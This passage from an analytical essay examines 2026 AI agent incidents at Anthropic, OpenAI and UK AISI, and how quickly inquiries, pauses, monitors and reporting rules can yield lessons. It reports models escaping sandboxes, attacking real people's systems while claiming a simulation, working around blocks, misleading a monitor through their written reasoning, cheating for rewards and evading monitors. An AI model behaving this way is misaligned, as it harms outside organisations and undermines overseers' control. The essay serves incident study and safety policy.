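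Replaying a run requires the model as well as its transcript. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check how the company read it. But most outsiders cannot check the replays, because Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation and the internal model is not available to the public.

### When the stated reason may not be the real one

Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not try to conceal its actions, as far as Anthropic could find. It was difficult to tell whether Claude's stated reasons drove its behaviour.

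To test this, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 percent. The gap was smaller for the internal model, 66 percent against 31 percent, during the period when it was trying to work out whether the internet was real.

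Anthropic takes these gaps as signs of bias, but the gaps probably overstate it. The fresh copies had not read an instruction saying there was no internet access, and that instruction is a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation. Researchers also asked the copies directly whether each result was real, whereas the model in the incident considered this only when it came up in its own reasoning. The replays in which Mythos 5 expressed doubt and carried on anyway avoid both problems.

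The researchers also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real people or systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88 percent of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, even though there was more evidence that the internet was real. It admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when writing what the researchers described as a private note, compared with 13 percent otherwise. The answers depended heavily on wording, so they are better evidence that the model's account was unstable than of what it believed.

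The last kind of evidence came from the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text. One tool translates this activity into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool produced a description indicating that they were real. A second tool, which compares the activity with patterns that normally precede particular words, showed slightly more signs of uncertainty in such passages than in comparable ones. But the first tool's descriptions can contain made-up claims, and the second tool only scores single words. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own, and the revised explanation would be almost as strong without them.

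### No single root cause

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause. It did find milder forms. In about 0.025 percent of training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the website or application was simulated, which was true in training. Because so much training takes place in simulations, models may learn to assume they are in one when unsure. But the model made such excuses less often as training went on, so training does not appear to have consistently rewarded them.

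Anthropic probably made matters worse when it chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two, one of which practised on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, for example by accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the version without these exercises much more usable, and the company released that one. It now says leaving the exercises out was a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it a wider range of such exercises. That copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

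This supports the idea that the exercises help but does not explain where the bias came from. Anthropic says that biased reasoning has generally declined across its models, and its two newest averaged below 2. But Mythos 5 scored worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and the company does not fully understand why.

### Waiting for an independent account

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement covers an initial eight weeks, which would have ended on 4 November if counted from 9 September, and both sides can agree to extend it. It allows METR to see transcripts from outside the incident period and employees to share confidential information, whereas OpenAI had confined METR and Redwood to a narrow set of dates. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December,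 so the revised explanation is still mainly Anthropic's own.

METR has published other work on Anthropic since then. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported wider access the same month. But wider access does not guarantee a fuller public account. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. That assessment concerned the speed of AI research, which involves more commercial secrets, so Anthropic may redact less of the incident report.

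A separate incident at UK AISI provides the closest thing to an outside check. In July the institute found that agents in its own cybersecurity tests had targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovery. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so a faulty connection could not explain them.

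Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated that test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The simulation has the same weakness as Anthropic's, but the study is valuable because investigators outside the company reached much the same view of the model. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which Anthropic had not done in its first account.

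## Whether lessons can arrive before the next AI failure

OpenAI published its explanation of the Hugging Face break-in 44 days after the break-in ended, and Anthropic replaced its first explanation of its own incidents after 41 days. Both companies were developing more capable models in the meantime. This suggests a pessimistic argument about learning from AI failures:

1. Preventing a repeat requires an explanation of the first failure.
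2. Explanations take months.
3. The next failure, or a more capable system, arrives sooner than that.
4. So the lesson comes too late to help.

People who hold parts of this argument are easier to find than people who hold all of it. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, warned that if something like the Hugging Face break-in happened in a year or two with far more capable systems, "we may not notice until it is too late". He used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads a small research nonprofit. He worries mainly about detection, not slow inquiries, but he also thinks companies are unusually likely to believe they have solved a problem when they have only applied "duct tape that will fall off later".

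Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the break-in, has argued that the next system will come quickly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she writes that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives AI that is better than the best people at everything (superintelligence) within a year.

Others expect limited failures to do some good. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that some people at OpenAI regard the break-in as a one-off and think later incidents will be less severe because controls have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will change more slowly, which limits how fast AI can transform society. They want a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected. Resilience is roughly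 the ability to absorb a failure and recover from it, so a more resilient society would get more chances to learn.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argued that adoption of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons. That lag would leave plenty of time for inquiries into failures in hospitals or power stations. It is less reassuring about the incidents of 2026, which happened while developers and their partners were testing models. A model that breaks out of a test can harm a hospital that has not adopted it.

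### Fixes that do not wait for an explanation

Some fixes have worked without an explanation of the failure. Machines with Microsoft's patches were safe from Code Red and Slammer before anyone had seen either worm, and the SEC approved circuit breakers for single shares 112 days before the official account of the flash crash. But when OpenAI's staff rebuilt their package store on 6 July 2026 without understanding what the agents were doing, the repair held for only 47 hours.

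The pessimistic argument also relies on an ambiguity in the word "explanation", which can mean what happened or why the model was disposed to do it. Establishing what happened need not take months, since Hugging Face published a technical timeline two weeks after the break-in ended. Neither company has published a complete account of the model's disposition, but a company can often block a behavior without knowing its cause.

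The argument is strongest where an agent can look for ways around a block, as OpenAI's agents did. Closing those routes one at a time may never be enough, and removing the agent's tendency to look for them probably requires some idea of where that tendency came from.

Anthropic's August 2026 measures are a useful test because the company introduced them before finishing its diagnosis. By 31 August, it had installed a classifier that monitors test runs for attempts to escape, aggressive probing or unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to confirm that every task could be solved, and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

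Nine days later, Anthropic's fuller assessment partly supported the advice about wording, since an explicit ban had stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays. It gave less support to another August recommendation, to monitor a model's thinking along with its actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning had misled one of Anthropic's own monitors. A company can install a monitor before it can explain a failure, but it may need the explanation to decide what the monitor should read.

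Outsiders can look for such weaknesses without waiting for an inquiry to end. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. They published an account of the work on 22 October, about three months after the break-in.

Anthropic had also tried to correct its models' training before any of the incidents came to light. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had taught the habit. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them, including ways to earn rewards by cheating. That month it also moved about 150 product engineers to a large new security effort. The company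 now says that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, which is where the July disclosures came from.

Anthropic trained a model on 80 faulty tasks to see how they could affect its behaviour. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face break-in, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' simulated systems. The same model did nothing as severe before this training, and neither did several released models.

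The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour. It can't show how many real incidents April's repairs prevented, because the researchers deliberately chose faulty tasks and an AI model invented the results of every action. The experiment is also an example of a lesson spreading quickly. OpenAI said on 21 July that it was responsible for the break-in, and within 41 days a competitor had used the published details to build a test.

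### How much can happen during an inquiry

Suppose that failures arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average of one every *T* months. The chance of at least one more during an inquiry lasting *t* months is

1 − e^(−t/T).

If failures happen once a quarter on average, the chance of another during a five-month inquiry, about as long as the flash crash inquiry, is 1 − e^(−5/3), or about 81 percent. For a six-week inquiry, about as long as OpenAI's, the chance is 1 − e^(−6/13), or about 37 percent.

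Investigators would have to finish in less than ten days to bring the chance below 10 percent. Hugging Face published its first account of the break-in that quickly, and OpenAI admitted responsibility eight days after the break-in ended. Explaining a model's behaviour that fast is harder. Anthropic tried within a week of starting its search and later had to withdraw part of what it had said.

The rate of one failure a quarter is an assumption, and the formula includes failures that the same lesson would not have prevented. If only one failure in four repeats the original fault, the chance of a repeat falls to 34 percent over five months and 11 percent over six weeks. Real failures are also not independent, because developers use similar tests and training methods. Anthropic found its first three incidents within three days of OpenAI's announcement, so no inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in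 could have been quick enough to prevent them.

A more capable model may arrive even if no failure occurs. METR measures capability partly by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

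Public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. In the 147 days between the flash crash and its official report, that horizon would go through about 1.3 doublings and reach about 68 hours. In the 44 days that OpenAI took, it would reach about 36 hours.

The doubling time may also shrink. METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that improves them.

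A longer time horizon doesn't show that a model is more likely to overstep its limits. METR measures it largely on software tasks, and the figure doesn't reflect a model's willingness to cause harm or how well a company contains it. In Anthropic's replays, newer models were sometimes safer than older ones and sometimes not. But if a more capable model does misbehave, it can probably cause more damage and find more ways around a block.

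Better models also help investigators, who needed AI agents to read the Hugging Face transcripts. But Kokotajlo warns that if companies automate AI research, people will depend on explanations written by AI systems while everything happens faster. He quotes an OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage deeply with the model's explanations all day. An inquiry that uses AI to work faster might produce a report on time that nobody could properly check.

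### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills reported for Axios on 26 September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. At that rate, which is much higher than one a quarter, another incident would certainly occur during any inquiry.

The count covered any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Examples included bypassing safeguards, setting up message boards, escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitors. It included internal tests and real-world events, whether or not the model's attempt succeeded. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the model misbehave. Most incidents were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

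The number also depends on how much testing a company does. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in a set of tests where escaping was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, a company that ran a million such tests would record 15,000 attempts from a single model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's May 2026 report, which documented 44 incidents across four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The two figures differ mainly because they count different things, and neither measures how often serious failures occur.

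Still, some of the cases were serious. OpenAI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in was the most severe incident the company had seen and its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

There are so many incidents that most will never be fully reconstructed. An investigator who spent one working day on each of 20,000 incidents would need about 80 years. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. That is sensible, but an incident's severity is a poor guide to whether it can teach something. The network scan of 27 June did little damage, yet it gave OpenAI one of its best chances to stop what followed.

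Developers can learn some lessons faster when small failures are frequent. If 1.5 percent of runs include an escape attempt, 10,000 runs should contain about 150 runs with one. A fix that halves the rate would leave about 75, and chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large. A developer could therefore test the fix in one batch of runs without explaining any of the attempts.

This works only if models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply trained their models to do well on alignment tests. Kokotajlo says the models that attacked Hugging Face had apparently received reasonable-looking scores on such tests.

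### Pausing until the inquiry ends

A developer could avoid a repeat failure during its inquiry by stopping the risky work until it can explain the first one. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in the summer of 2026, but neither appears to have waited for its inquiry to end.

Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own tests. For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. It resumed work once new safeguards were in place, without waiting until it understood the models. By 31 August it had restarted both kinds of test and most of the training, though it described its alignment assessment as "still ongoing".

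*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. On 18 August, eight days before it published its explanation, the company said it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

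OpenAI had another reason besides the break-in. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that on 7 August OpenAI had paused some work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both developments. In late September, after the further incidents had come to light, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Resuming again depended on protections and improvements, not on a finished explanation.

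Even a partial pause can help a good deal. In the quarterly example, if a company stopped the work that produced three-quarters of its failures, the chance of another failure within five months would fall from 81 to 34 percent.

A developer that stopped all work on new models for five months would fall roughly 1.3 or 1.4 doublings behind a competitor that kept to METR's trend, and would probably lose some customers. A pause in testing also harms safety, because developers use the tests to find out what a model can do.

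It is also unclear when a long pause should end. Cotra writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. A company might wait indefinitely for a complete explanation of its model's behaviour. If it instead set its own condition for ending the pause, it could choose an easy one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

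More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter. Kokotajlo thinks the companies have not yet slowed meaningfully. He suggests cutting the share of computing power that each uses for AI research from about half to, for example, 10 percent. Outsiders could then judge the slowdown by checking whether progress towards automating AI research fell below its trend.

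OpenAI has also introduced automatic pauses for individual runs. Its new monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to stop the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. On 19 July, staff took five and a half hours after the first alert to begin stopping the agents. Thirty minutes would still be too slow to stop anything like Slammer, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed more than a day.

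### What reporting deadlines can speed up

Governments have mostly responded to slow disclosure with deadlines for notifying the authorities. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to sending a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. A final report, including a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

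Even if all these rules had applied to the Hugging Face break-in, they would have changed the timing very little. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, announced it the next day and published its report on 26 August. A deadline that runs from discovery also doesn't make discovery happen sooner, and Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for at least six months.

The two state laws did not require OpenAI to disclose the break-in. Booth reported that they cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version legislators first passed would have covered the break-in, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it.

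A lower threshold would also have a drawback. If every attempted sandbox escape required a report, regulators could receive tens of thousands and easily miss the important ones. A rule limited to unauthorised access to outsiders' systems would be more manageable, and would have covered the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's four incidents.

Early notice can be useful even without an explanation. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July was incomplete, but it led Anthropic to search its own records. An announcement in May, after OpenAI's agents reached the internet, might have started that search two months sooner.

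### Investigators with access before the failure

Aviation authorities do much of the preparation for an inquiry before an accident happens. They require aircraft to carry flight recorders, and they decide who will investigate and what access the investigators will have. Investigators can also issue urgent recommendations long before their final report.

METR's July 2026 proposal would bring some of this to AI. According to The Decoder, outside investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also have models retrained without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, but says narrower first inquiries could give the public basic facts sooner.

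Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies permanently, with the same access as employees. This would speed up the parts of an inquiry that depend on access. The METR and Redwood investigators arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the break-in ended and found that their first set of transcripts was incomplete. Apollo also argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the break-in, which arose much earlier in development. That fits OpenAI's chronology, in which the first message board appeared during training in May. However, Apollo has an interest in the proposal, since it is trying to become such an evaluator.

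Evaluators who work inside a company also need its goodwill, unless a law guarantees their access. Anthropic says it redacted key evidence from METR's October assessment to avoid revealing information that could speed up competitors' work. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the conclusions. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments made in private.

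Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to examine the systemic failures behind the incidents as a step toward regulation. Congress can compel testimony and documents, which METR cannot, but congressional staff may not be able to interpret millions of lines of agents' reasoning. METR's president, Painter (2026), told senators in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". A body with legal powers and METR's expertise could do more than Congress or METR alone, but it would take time to create and would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

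The records also need protection, because an AI agent, unlike an aircraft, may try to alter them. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. Replays like Anthropic's would also require a saved copy of the model, and preferably of the test environment.

Urgent recommendations do not always save lives, even in aviation. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency directive telling pilots what to do if false sensor readings made the software push the aircraft's nose down. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed after the same software responded to false readings, and all 157 people on board died.

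The second crash came 132 days after the first, but Indonesian investigators took 361 days to publish their final report on the first. The directive had arrived before the second crash, but it failed because it left the software unchanged and relied on pilots to overcome it. Within days of the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft without waiting for a final report on either crash. Grounding was far more expensive than the directive, but it did not require pilots to diagnose anything.

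The AI equivalent of an urgent recommendation might be a notice telling developers to disconnect a type of test or stop using a faulty package store. Such notices would help only if investigators were willing to recommend expensive steps on incomplete evidence and developers who had not yet had an incident took the notices seriously.

### A first failure that leaves no second chance

Some AI researchers fear a failure so severe that nobody could act on its lessons afterwards, even if the explanation came immediately.

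Earlier, limited failures could still help to prevent it. Suppose that each failure has a 1 percent chance of being unrecoverable, independently of the others. On average, 99 limited failures would come first, which sounds like ample warning. But at one failure a quarter, the chance of an unrecoverable one within five years would be

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18 percent.

The 1 percent is invented, and the real figure would not stay constant. It should fall if people learn from the limited failures, and it could rise as models become more capable. A long series of survivable failures is therefore weak evidence about whether the next one will be survivable, particularly if a new model has just replaced the one that failed.

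Kokotajlo expects the danger to grow mainly because companies plan to automate AI research. He says the resulting groups of agents could be hundreds of times larger than the group of roughly one thousand that attacked Hugging Face, and better at hiding evidence. Kapoor and colleagues reject the idea that superintelligence would overcome every organisational and social obstacle. They also report that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers agents produced in their first tests.

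That result is a reason to doubt the shortest forecasts, but it doesn't show how bad a failure could be, because an agent that can't write a good research paper might still be able to attack a hospital or a power grid. Resilience would help with many such failures. For example, hospitals with working backups could recover from an attack whatever its cause. Resilience would help much less if AI systems gained lasting control over the institutions responsible for recovery. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that could happen, and the incidents of 2026 don't resolve the disagreement, because people regained control each time.

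Engineers in some industries already design for accidents that have never happened. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has audited the security of nuclear plants, told Booth that operators often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Developers could do the same when they test a model's hacking ability, although they would learn less about what it can do online. An OpenAI employee warned Booth that nobody can patch everything "a creative AI can do", but physical disconnection is at least more reliable than a package store that connects to the internet.

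Developers can also create failures in simulation, as Anthropic did with its 80 faulty tasks, and study them before anything similar happens in a real system. But a model may recognise the simulation and behave differently than it would in real use. Someone also has to think of the failure in advance, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not expect a package store to be used as a message board.
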